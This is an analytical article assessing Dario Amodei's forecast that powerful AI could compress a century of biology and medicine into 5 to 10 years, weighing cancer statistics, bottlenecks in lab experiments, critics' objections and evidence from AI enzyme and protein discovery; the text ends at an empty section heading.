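# The biology and health forecast in Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace"

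## What Amodei predicted and on what conditions

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* on his website. The essay describes what the world might look like if advanced artificial intelligence turns out well. Its best-known claim is that once AI reaches a certain strength, it could fit the progress that human biologists would have made in biology and medicine over the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years. Amodei called this the "compressed 21st century".

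Amodei is a former biologist. In a February 2026 interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he said that he studied physics and then took a doctorate in biophysics because he wanted to understand living systems in order to cure disease. His laboratory work included measuring proteins in bulk with mass spectrometry and building probes to study small groups of neurons.

Amodei wrote that the whole exercise was "unavoidably going to consist of guesses". His list of medical predictions followed no rigorous method, and he expected it to "almost certainly prove wrong in the details". He thought a group of specialists should write a better version and offered his own as a starting prompt for them. He did claim that his guesses would capture the general character of what is coming. It is therefore fairer to judge the forecast by the scale and timing of the progress than by each prediction,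 and the timing depends on his definition of "powerful AI".

### Powerful AI and the start of the clock

Amodei's term for the AI he has in mind is "powerful AI". He prefers it to "artificial general intelligence", which he finds imprecise and loaded with hype. The definition has several parts:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
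- It has every means of working that a person at a computer has: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It uses them to order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions, with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and does them alone, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
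- The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate problems or collaborate as human colleagues do.

His short version is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The AI of December 2026 clearly has some of this. Models see, hear, write, browse and operate a computer, and they can run laboratory machines connected to one. They work much faster than people and in teams. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic set about 950 Claude agents to search a huge DNA database. The agents found, mostly on their own, a set of enzymes that resembles the gene-editing tool CRISPR. AI systems have also proved theorems that had been open for decades, which leaves little doubt that they meet the mathematical part of the intelligence test.

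The dispute is about biology. Anthropic's own experts did not know what the new enzymes do, and by October the find had become controversial, as Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Amodei's definition also requires more than a search. He wants "a virtual biologist who performs all the tasks biologists do", including experiments, and he complains in the essay that people keep mistaking this for a better tool for analysing data. Agents now complete long software jobs unaided, but it is still unclear whether they could run a biology project alone for weeks at the level of a Nobel laureate.

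The 5-to-10-year period starts only when powerful AI exists. In 2024 Amodei thought that could happen "as early as 2026", though he allowed that it might take much longer, and he set the question aside for the rest of the essay. He also wrote that everything on his list might be achieved "7-12 years from now" on an aggressive timeline, or between 2031 and 2036. But he named no test for whether powerful AI has arrived, so readers can disagree about the forecast's deadline. It is 2036 if powerful AI arrived in 2026, and there is no deadline yet if it has not arrived.

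### The seven predictions

To picture a compressed century, Amodei suggests asking what people could do without AI in the next hundred years, or what "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts" would bring. (CAR-T is a treatment in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack a cancer.) He answers with seven predictions.

1. Infectious disease: reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections. He thinks mRNA vaccines, which researchers can redesign quickly for a new germ, point the way to "vaccines for anything". A footnote makes an exception for fast-evolving germs such as the drug-resistant strains found in hospitals, which could prove "especially stubborn". Whether these diseases vanish everywhere depends, he says, on poverty and inequality.
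2. Cancer: the elimination of most of it. Cuts of 95% or more in both deaths and new cases "seem possible". He expects cancer to be the hardest of these diseases to destroy completely, and would not be surprised if some rare, difficult cancers persisted.
3. Genetic disease: embryo screening prevents most of it, and a safer descendant of CRISPR may cure most of it in people already alive. Conditions that affect a large share of the body's cells may hold out longest.
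4. Alzheimer's disease: prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means once researchers understand the cause. Damage already done "may be very difficult to reverse".
5. Most other ailments, including diabetes, obesity, heart disease and autoimmune disease: improved treatment. He considers most of these easier than cancer and notes that deaths from heart disease have already fallen by more than half.
6. "Biological freedom": people gain full control over their weight, appearance, reproduction and other bodily processes. He gives no figure, and says that equal access will be a problem.
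7. Lifespan: a doubling, to about 150 years. A footnote concedes that nobody may be able to tell within the 5 to 10 years that it has happened. After that, people might gain extra years fast enough to live as long as they like, though he adds that biology may not permit it.

Amodei predicts a numerical result only for cancer and lifespan. He acknowledges that the lifespan figure may be impossible to check on time, which leaves cancer as the prediction that ordinary health statistics could confirm or refute on schedule.

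### Checking the cancer trend

In support of his cancer prediction, Amodei writes that cancer death rates have been dropping about 2% a year for decades, so human science is already on course to eliminate most cancer this century. He argues that AI would make this happen sooner.

A cancer death rate that falls 2% a year is 0.98ⁿ of its starting level after *n* years, so it is 64% lower after 50 years and 87% lower after 100. A century at this pace would remove most cancer deaths, but Amodei's 95% reduction would take about 148 years. Achieving it in a decade would require the rate to fall about 26% every year.

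The actual decline in cancer death rates is also slower than 2% a year. *Cancer in the US*, a University of Texas Medical Branch audio piece on the American Cancer Society's newest report, puts it at about 1.5% a year over the past ten years. Slashdot's *Cancer Death Rates Fall One-Third in US Since 1990s*, which summarises an analysis in *The Economist*, gives an age-adjusted drop of about a third. Spread over roughly 30 years, that is about 1.3% a year.

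| Yearly fall in the death rate | Total fall after 50 years | Total fall after 100 years | Years until a 95% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (Amodei's figure) | 64% | 87% | 148 |
| 1.5% (past ten years) | 53% | 78% | 198 |
| 1.3% (since the 1990s) | 48% | 73% | 229 |

At the recent pace, the 95% cut would take about two more centuries, so achieving it in ten years would require a twentyfold speed-up. Amodei's basic forecast is a tenfold speed-up, though he says he is open to the idea of even faster progress, with a thousand years' worth in 5 to 10 years.

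The decline in cancer deaths is also partly due to people smoking less, which prevented more than 3 million American cancer deaths since 1975, according to Slashdot's summary. Faster laboratory work would not have made people quit ten times sooner. But the same summary has an example that fits Amodei's forecast fairly well. Britain began vaccinating teenage girls in 2008 against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer, and within 15 years the rate of that cancer among women in their twenties had fallen by 90%. One good biological tool can reduce a particular cancer far faster than the average for all cancers. Even so, the vaccine took 15 years to show this effect, partly because the girls had to grow up first.

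### How the forecast changed in the retelling

Amodei repeated the forecast at Davos in January 2025 and later on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised the CBS version in *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026), reporting that if AI can work alongside top scientists, medicine might advance ten times as fast and bring treatments for most cancers, prevention of Alzheimer's and even a doubled lifespan. This condition is looser than the one in the essay. Critics sometimes left the condition out. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic of the AI industry, attacked Amodei's "ridiculous claims about doubling life span in the next decade", which counts the decade from the present.

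In August 2026 Amodei wrote that telling people AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring", and that most people thought it deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote in the post, which the AI policy publication Transformer quoted. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, noted that Anthropic expected to list its shares within weeks.

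On 23 September, Amodei shared news of the enzyme discovery and wrote that curing most diseases in the next 5 to 10 years sounds hard to achieve but might still be possible if AI is used at every stage of biomedical research and development. The Chinese portal 新浪网 reported the post in *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病* (2026). The condition is now how widely AI is used. The report of the post does not mention how capable the AI must be, and the 5 to 10 years run from the day he wrote it.

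In a 42-minute roadshow video for Anthropic's share sale, dated 10 November, Amodei named cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness and told investors they would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, quotes the passage along with his next remark, that "if we do this right" humanity can have an "age of miracles". Neither remark mentions powerful AI. EconoTimes pointed out in *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) that the 2024 essay had made the timeline depend on powerful AI and had set different goals for the four diseases. The goal was improved treatment for heart disease and prevention for Alzheimer's, with a warning about patients who already have it. One sentence in the essay, about children growing up to hear of disease as people now hear of scurvy or smallpox, is as sweeping as the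 video, but Amodei introduced it with the words "I hope".

The dates have hardly changed. Less than a decade from November 2026 ends in 2036, as did the essay's aggressive timeline. But the essay's timeline depended on one optimistic assumption, while the later forecast uses the unconditional "will be".

Anthropic's own medical work was at a much earlier stage. Citing a company update of 27 October, Ramesh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* that Anthropic had partnerships with six organisations developing medicines and had started its own drug programmes, some for rare childhood diseases. Most of this work was preclinical, the stage of research in cells and animals before tests in people. Clinical trials then proceed from small safety studies (Phase I) to first tests of whether the drug has an effect (Phase II) and large studies to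 confirm it (Phase III), after which a regulator decides on approval. Ramesh also cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who estimates that a new drug typically takes about ten years to develop. Hassabis hopes that AI will reduce this to months or even weeks. Without a large reduction, a drug now in preclinical work would take most of Amodei's decade to reach patients outside trials.

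### The charge of selling shares

Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years is impossible. Others objected to making such a claim in a pitch to investors. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) quotes the biotech executive Rami Elghandour, who said it reeked "of desperation". Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).

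Amodei anticipated this criticism. In the 2024 essay, he wrote that Anthropic mostly talked about the risks of AI because companies that advertise the benefits "can come off like propagandists", and because he thought it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", traders' slang for praising what you own.

The share sale cannot explain where the forecast came from, since Amodei published it two years earlier with the same 5 to 10 years in it, though he already ran Anthropic then and so was not disinterested. The sale is a more plausible explanation for the wording. The unconditional version came out while investors were deciding whether to buy. Nine days later, on 19 November, the day the shares began trading, Amodei returned to something close to the original. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026) reports him as saying that sufficiently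 powerful AI, working with people, could compress a century of progress into a decade. "At this point, all we have are early results," he added, and trials "will still take time". However, the investors also had a letter from Anthropic's seven founders that used the more cautious phrase "potentially curing".

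## Why Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up

Amodei bases his forecast on an argument about what slows science down, and he takes its central idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help. Amodei applies the same reasoning to intelligence. For any task, he asks how much faster or better people could do it if they had more intelligence and everything else stayed the same. He calls this improvement the marginal returns to intelligence. Where the returns are low, something other than intelligence is the limiting factor.

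### What limits a very intelligent scientist

His list of limiting factors, which he describes as a guess, has five entries:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might do little better, except by getting a bigger particle accelerator built sooner.
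- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors multiply, so even a huge increase in computing power extends a prediction only slightly.
- **Human constraints.** These include laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei thinks the main obstacles in biology are slow experiments, poor data and complexity. He expects all the limits on progress except physical laws to loosen over time. Scientists working with AI might replace an animal experiment with a test in a lab dish, or build an instrument that collects the missing data. He therefore expects AI to achieve relatively little at first and more as it finds ways around the obstacles.

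This puts Amodei between two camps, which he described on the Lex Fridman Podcast. One camp expects AI to keep designing better AI until, in his caricature, every possible technology exists five days after AI overtakes humans. He objected that new hardware takes a long time to produce and that living things are too complex to simulate fully. In biology, he said, "just running the experiment is going to beat any modeling".

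The other camp points out that computers did surprisingly little for productivity and expects AI to spread just as slowly. Amodei has more sympathy for this view. He placed the economist Tyler Cowen in this camp, which he described as expecting radical change to take 50 or 100 years. Cowen reprinted the air-force passage in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), but he considers human failings and legal constraints more binding than Amodei does. Amodei argued that a few determined people inside a large organisation, helped by fear of competitors, eventually get it to change. He called his own estimate of 5 to 10 years "just an instinct".

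### One major discovery a year

Amodei imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that would run experiments to produce new data and invent better ways to measure. This is his answer to the many biologists who doubt that AI can do much for them because they think it can only analyse data, not produce more of it or improve its quality. On the podcast he imagined giving 1,000 AI graduate students to a professor who now has 50 human ones. The AI students would read the literature, order equipment, check images for contamination and choose the next experiment, sometimes hiring a human assistant to do the physical work. He thinks the AI systems would later lead the laboratory.

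Amodei expects most of the acceleration to come from a small number of discoveries. He estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, and that together these "arguably" drive more than half of its progress. Most of them are tools for observing or changing what happens inside living things.

CRISPR is his main example. Bacteria store fragments of DNA from viruses that have attacked them. They make RNA copies of these fragments, which guide a cutting protein to any matching DNA. Researchers realised that they could supply their own guide to cut a gene of their choice, and so disable or rewrite it. Another example is optogenetics, in which researchers give a neuron a gene for a light-sensitive protein and can then make the cell fire by shining light on it. Before optogenetics, they could often see that a group of neurons was active during some behaviour but couldn't tell whether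 those neurons caused it.

Amodei's crucial claim is that such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented, creative researchers. He thinks that hundreds remain to be made and that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from them.

These numbers are estimates from his own experience, and he cites no study for them. To get the full tenfold increase, the everyday work of turning discoveries into knowledge and treatments also has to speed up. If major discoveries account for exactly half of progress and only that half speeds up tenfold, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast.

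### Whether skill sets the pace

Amodei gives three reasons for thinking that these discoveries depend on skill. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly. Many could have come years earlier, and successful projects often start small, without massive funding.

Repeat success suggests skill, but a scientist with one famous result also gets more money, better students and more chances to try again. Amodei does not compare scientists with similar resources, which would be necessary to separate skill from these advantages. CRISPR is also a poor example of the pattern. According to the review *Perspectives of RNAi, CUADb and CRISPR/Cas as Innovative Antisense Technologies*, so many groups contributed that it is hard to credit any one person or team.

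In February 2026, Amodei told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that researchers invented many of these techniques "very much as a matter of serendipity", according to the transcript in Sozai's *Anthropic’s CEO*. This seems to conflict with his claim in the essay that the pattern suggests "skill and not random search". Both can be true if the luck was that one person happened to know two facts from distant fields, in which case an AI that had read everything would need less of it.

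CRISPR is also his example of a discovery that came late. He writes that biologists had known of it since the 1980s, as part of the bacterial immune system, and took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. The published histories show that they did not know it was an immune system for most of that time:

| Year | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Strange repeated sequences in the DNA of the bacterium *E. coli* |
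| 2005 | The stretches between the repeats match the DNA of viruses |
| 2007 | First experimental proof that the system protects bacteria |
| 2011 | A second RNA molecule that works with the guide |
| 2012 | A single guide RNA can direct the cut to a chosen piece of DNA |

The Japanese group that found the repeats had too little DNA sequence data to work out their function, according to the review *Cas13d*. In 2005, three teams independently matched the stretches between the repeats to viruses, as *Gene editing therapy for cardiovascular diseases* recounts. They did so at about the same time, which suggests that a lack of data had delayed the discovery more than a lack of genius. Researchers turned the system into a programmable tool in 2012, according to *CRISPR-Cas gene editing technology and its application prospect in medicinal plants*, only five years after it was proven to be an immune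 system. Amodei told Douthat that someone could have made the connection "30 years ago", which would be 1996, nine years before anyone had matched the sequences to viruses.

Still, better and faster thinking would probably have saved some of the 25 years, though the histories don't show how many. The repeats attracted little interest at first, according to *From Origin to the Present*, and the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica later linked them to viruses by comparing DNA sequences. An AI system could have run that comparison every time a laboratory published a new virus sequence.

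CRISPR fits his point about small beginnings better. *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology* describes how Mojica came across the repeats as a doctoral student working on a salt-loving microbe, and had to search the older literature by hand. But with so many small projects, some will succeed even if the odds for each are poor, so Amodei would also need to count the failures to show that ingenuity matters more than money. Mojica's cheap comparison also depended on DNA sequences that other laboratories had paid to produce.

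### Why ten times and not a hundred

If intelligence were the only limit, millions of AI scientists should produce much more than a tenfold speed-up. Amodei stops at tenfold because experiments take time and because some discoveries have serial dependence, meaning that one must be finished before the next can begin. But he thinks many discoveries, "perhaps most", are independent, so researchers can pursue them in parallel.

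This is why he is open to 1,000 years of progress in ten years but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one. Both average a hundred times today's pace, but a single year leaves no time to try again after an experiment fails.

Running more projects in parallel can speed up discovery even if no project gets faster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that biology makes one major discovery a year, each from a five-year project. When powerful AI arrives, laboratories begin starting ten times as many projects, each as promising as before. For the first five years only the old projects finish, producing five discoveries. Over the next five years, ten projects finish each year, producing 50 more. The total after ten years is 55 discoveries, which would have taken 55 years at the old pace. This is near the low end of the 50 to 100 years of progress that Amodei expects.

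AI could shorten the projects too. But if half of a five-year project is spent waiting for cells to grow or animals to age, and nothing can shorten that wait, the project would still take two and a half years even if AI did the thinking instantly.

| | Discoveries in 5 years | Discoveries in 10 years | Steps completed in a dependent chain in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 5 | 10 | 2 |
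| Ten times the projects, five years each | 5 | 55 | 2 |
| Ten times the projects, two and a half years each | 30 | 80 | 4 |

The illustration supports the ten-year forecast much better than the five-year one. Even with the shorter projects, it produces only 30 discoveries after five years, well short of 50. It also gives less reason to expect any cure that needs a long chain of discoveries. CRISPR itself came from such a chain, since nobody could test whether the system fought viruses until someone had thought to connect the two.

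Ten times as many projects would also need roughly ten times the laboratory space, animals, instruments and trained staff, unless each project needed fewer experiments. Copies of an AI model supply none of these. Amodei might reply that breakthroughs are cheap. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he put spending on this kind of discovery at about $1 billion a year, compared with about $2 trillion for health care. Spending $10 billion a year is affordable, but nobody knows beforehand which projects will succeed, so funders have to pay for the failures too.

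The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turned Amodei's question about marginal returns into a mathematical model. He treats research as a set of tasks and combines them with a kind of average in which the slowest tasks count most. In his main example, a third of research spending goes on machines and other non-labour costs. If AI becomes infinitely good at every task it performs, and *h* is the share of today's human tasks that people still do, the largest possible speed-up is

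1 / (⅔ × *h*)²

If AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks, *h* is 0.75 and progress can be at most four times as fast. If it takes over 90%, the limit is 225 times. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over slightly more than half.

Even these limits are generous, because the formula also treats microscopes and other laboratory machines as infinitely productive. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, but possibly only modest ones in drug development, where much of the work is experiments. The gain in biology depends heavily on laboratory robots, because an AI that tells a technician what to do has not taken over the technician's task.

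Jones's limits, however, apply to a fixed research budget. Society could exceed them by spending more, and the extra projects in the illustration depend on that spending. The model does not rule out Amodei's tenfold speed-up, but it suggests that much of the gain might require more spending on laboratories as well as on computing.

### Readers who found the forecast too tame

Some readers thought Amodei was far too cautious. One commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that he seemed to assume AI would stay only a little smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. Another argued that human-like robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold compared with working through people. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #86*, an issue of his newsletter, that "you really can go extremely fast", assuming a rich society that badly wanted the results, relaxed some of its checks and found experiments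 that avoided ethical and regulatory restrictions.

Amodei had expected this reaction, and in a footnote he told readers who found the essay "pretty tame" to "touch grass", internet slang for getting back in touch with reality. He added that tame is good for society, because the pace he describes is probably close to the most that people can absorb. In another footnote he accepts that AI will probably help build better AI, but says the other limiting factors will reduce the effect on science. On the podcast he said that commenters who imagined AI producing vast amounts of energy were "missing the point", because energy does not solve the problems that hold biology back.

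The researcher Matthew Barnett replied that a forecast should describe what is likely to happen, regardless of what society is ready for. This is a fair criticism of the footnote, which mixes a prediction with a preference. But the tenfold estimate for biology does not depend on the footnote, since Amodei derives it from how long experiments take. Robots could work through the night and relieve the shortage of trained lab workers, but a mouse would still take just as long to grow old, so robots would do more to increase the number of experiments than to shorten the slowest ones.

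An Anthropic employee in the LessWrong discussion agreed with Amodei that people would probably not want change to come so fast. The employee still estimated a 30% to 40% chance that technologies such as nanotechnology and star-sized energy collectors would arrive within the essay's 5 to 10 years if powerful AI comes from roughly today's methods.

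## Whether experiments and data hold biology back more than intelligence does

Amodei and his critics in biology agree that experiments are slow but disagree about how much extra intelligence would help. Most of the critics expect AI to be useful, but they think laboratories lack time and good data more than they lack ideas.

### Slow cells and expensive DNA

Niko McCarty, a founding editor of the publisher Asimov Press, replied to Amodei in November 2024 in *Levers for Biological Progress*. McCarty argues that many of biology's bottlenecks are "biophysical, rather than computational".

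One of his examples is cloning, which here means copying a piece of DNA, pasting it into a loop of DNA and putting the loop into living cells, often bacteria that copy it as they multiply. Nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires it. Each step takes several hours to a day, and the whole job can take a week. After that, the pace of the experiment depends on how fast the cells divide. The bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, but human cells divide about once a day.

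The cost of materials is another constraint. The price of reading a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but it has been flat or rising since 2020. To test a computer-designed protein of 1,000 amino acids, a laboratory needs a gene 3,000 letters long, which costs about $300. A model can propose a thousand such proteins very cheaply, but the genes to test them would cost about $300,000.

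McCarty also points out how little biologists can predict. If they move a gene from the small plant *Arabidopsis* into *E. coli*, nobody can reliably predict whether the bacterium will make a working protein. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe, yet hundreds of its roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes have unknown functions. Animals are even harder to predict. When researchers deleted a gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40% died as newborns, while the rest survived and seemed normal.

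The lack of understanding is a more serious problem for Amodei than the week of cloning. A laboratory can clone many genes in the same week, so the delay matters most when each experiment has to wait for the last. McCarty estimates that his own remedies, faster-growing bacteria or cloning without living cells, would save only a day or two.

### Why laboratories are hard to automate

If robots could do the work, AI could at least run many more experiments. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, the head of FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for science, on a project in his London laboratory that kept failing. It took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket in a cell-culture well was interfering with an enzyme. To catch this, a robot would have to pick up the dish and notice an oily residue that should not be there. Until robots can do that, Rodriques wrote,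 "humans will probably stay significantly in the loop".

Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, described a related problem to Transformer. He said laboratory work is harder to automate than factory work because a laboratory worker keeps making small decisions based on faint signals, while a factory robot repeats the same movements. Kimmel thinks superintelligence and better hardware could make robot laboratories more realistic, but that engineers still cannot build anything like the human hand.

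The gasket story partly supports Amodei's view, because the human scientists missed the problem for six months too. An AI system with data on which chemicals leak from rubber might have found it sooner, but it would still have needed a camera on every dish and a robot that could handle the dishes.

### Why AlphaFold worked

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best-known case of AI replacing years of laboratory work. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which determines what it can stick to. Working out the shapes of a handful of proteins could take a doctoral student most of a decade. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, and it has now done so for more than 200 million proteins, according to Ramesh.

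Transformer attributes this success to features of the problem that cancer research lacks:

| | Protein shapes | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Data to learn from | The Protein Data Bank, a huge archive in a standard format | No equivalent archive |
| Answer required | A three-dimensional shape | Anything from a simple drug to a living cell therapy |
| Way to check the answer | Established laboratory methods for measuring the shape | Tests in animals and people, often lasting years |

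Cancer is also more than 200 diseases, and a tumour sends out chemical signals that affect organs it has not yet reached. A biopsy captures some of the tumour's cells at a single moment. Measuring what is inside a cell usually kills it, so researchers cannot watch the same cells become resistant to a drug. This limit may not be permanent, because two newer methods that McCarty describes track RNA in living cells. Researchers either draw a tiny amount of fluid from the cell with a fine pipette or engineer cells to export their RNA in protective particles.

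Some measurements are slow with any instrument. Martin Borch Jensen, the chief scientist of Gordian Biotechnology, told Transformer that AI will be held up wherever researchers need "data that we can't scale". Kimmel's example is the lifespan of primates. A laboratory cannot keep nearly as many monkeys as it can measure cells, and each result would take decades.

Old records may not fill the gap. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe wrote that his field has "piles and piles of data", but "we don't know how to clean this stuff up and categorize it", and perhaps nobody can. Language models are good at reading messy documents, so this objection has probably weakened. But they cannot recover facts that nobody wrote down, and few laboratories would have recorded what their gaskets were made of.

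AlphaFold also complicates the critics' case. Biologists had been adding to the Protein Data Bank for decades before anyone could use it to predict protein shapes as well as AlphaFold does. By then progress required a better method, so intelligence had become the limiting factor. Amodei's forecast depends on how many other problems in biology have reached that stage.

### Whether AI could produce the missing data

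Amodei answers that AI would run experiments and invent better instruments as well as analyse existing data. He names many of the same obstacles as McCarty, who quotes his complaint that biological data is lacking "not so much in quantity, but quality". When Amodei measured proteins in bulk, he could not tell which cells they came from.

McCarty agrees with much of this. He finds Amodei's vision inspiring and expects progress in biology to speed up. He thinks researchers could remove the bottlenecks without AI, but would probably do it faster with it. The two differ mainly over what comes first, which McCarty compares to the chicken and the egg. He wants faster experiments and better measurements so that researchers can train more capable models, while Amodei expects powerful AI to deliver the experiments and measurements.

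McCarty gives the example of mapping every connection in a mouse brain, which the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated would take 17 years and cost $10 billion. E11 Bio, a non-profit research group, hopes to develop technology that could do it for less than $100 million. Although this is only a target, it suggests that ingenuity can sometimes reduce a limit that looks physical.

Anthropic (2026) argued the opposite of the critics in February, when it announced partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. It said that biology produces data on an unprecedented scale and that the "fundamental bottleneck" is turning the data into validated insights. Anthropic and the critics can both be right because they mean different data. Public databases hold enormous numbers of DNA sequences, but few records cover the full course of a disease in a living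 body.

### Claude's enzyme discovery

Anthropic began with a plentiful kind of data. It formed a biology group in spring 2026 to see whether general AI models could speed up the discovery of natural molecular machines such as CRISPR, according to its paper *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). This tests Amodei's central claim that such discoveries could come ten times as often.

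*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. The team told the agents to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and ran each task, and another reviewed it. The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours without human input. They collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

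An agent made the discovery during a detour, when it read the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme and noticed a repeating pattern. Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats, looked for similar known systems and checked what other researchers had published. Anthropic named the system ART. It occurs in viruses that infect bacteria and consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. The row resembles the one in CRISPR, but ART lacks the cas genes that accompany CRISPR.

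Human scientists did all the laboratory work, according to a company statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). They found that the row of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In earlier published data on one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the viral RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the repeats probably have a function. The team had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and had no evidence of gene editing.

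Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) collects other scientists' reactions. The CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang called the work "genuinely intriguing". Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the results were preliminary and did not explain the mechanism. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said such systems do "grunt work" very well when experts direct them, and pointed out that the paper's six authors include four senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gave the agents more credit for judging what mattered in the data, but said most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

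Someone may also have found ART earlier. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that other researchers say they have studied the same structures since 2022. One of them, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, described the patterns in his doctoral work at the University of Copenhagen and had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot prove that it did, but he suspects the search relied on more existing knowledge and human guidance than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Outsiders cannot check the overlap because his work is unpublished.

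Even if Claude was first, ART is roughly where CRISPR was in 1987, 25 years before researchers turned it into a programmable tool. The agents completed the first step very quickly, using sequences that other laboratories had already collected. The later steps need experiments and will probably take less time than they did for CRISPR. That is partly because biologists now have far more sequences and better tools, so a quick result would not be due entirely to AI.

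### AI that designs proteins and experiments

Protein design provides better evidence for Amodei's view, because laboratories have tested the results. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that two Claude models designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. The models succeeded for 14 of 15 targets. Depending on the setup, 22% to 35% of the individual designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%.

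A laboratory usually has to test about seven to ten designs to find one that binds, but at Claude's rate it needs to test only about three to five. The same number of experiments therefore yields roughly 1.5 to 3.5 times as many binders. The design stage, which used to take a specialist weeks or months per target, has also become much quicker.

Two outside companies made and tested the proteins, a step that still takes weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Suppose design once took eight weeks and testing takes three. If AI made design instantaneous, the whole process would take three weeks instead of eleven, less than a fourfold speedup. Further gains would have to come from faster laboratory work. One of the testing companies, Adaptyv Bio, already uses robots and makes proteins without living cells, by running the cell's protein-making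 machinery outside the cell. This removes one of the waits McCarty complained about.

Intelligence can also reduce laboratory work, because better predictions can replace experiments. Collison, in *Arc Discoveries*, describes an antibody design method from the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation. The method has success rates of up to 22%, so researchers may need to screen only a few dozen candidates instead of thousands.

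It is less clear that AI can invent new kinds of tools. To Vima reports that the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna led a team that used AI to design DNA-editing enzymes with sequences never observed in nature. But the gene-editing researcher Ben Kleinstiver said in Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* that he did not yet see any new editing capabilities. Amodei's forecast depends on discoveries that let biologists do things they could not do before, and new versions of existing enzymes may not do that.

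FutureHouse, Rodriques's organisation, has let AI direct a whole research project. In *Robin*, Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) gave a team of AI agents the problem of dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The agents read the literature and proposed helping cells in the retina to clear away debris. They then chose drugs to test, analysed the results and suggested the next experiments. They settled on ripasudil, an existing eye drug, which improved this clearing in cultured cells. People carried out the experiments, much as Amodei imagines hired assistants doing for AI systems. The study did not test whether the drug helps patients, or compare the agents with a human team working on the same problem.

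### Predicting what a cell will do

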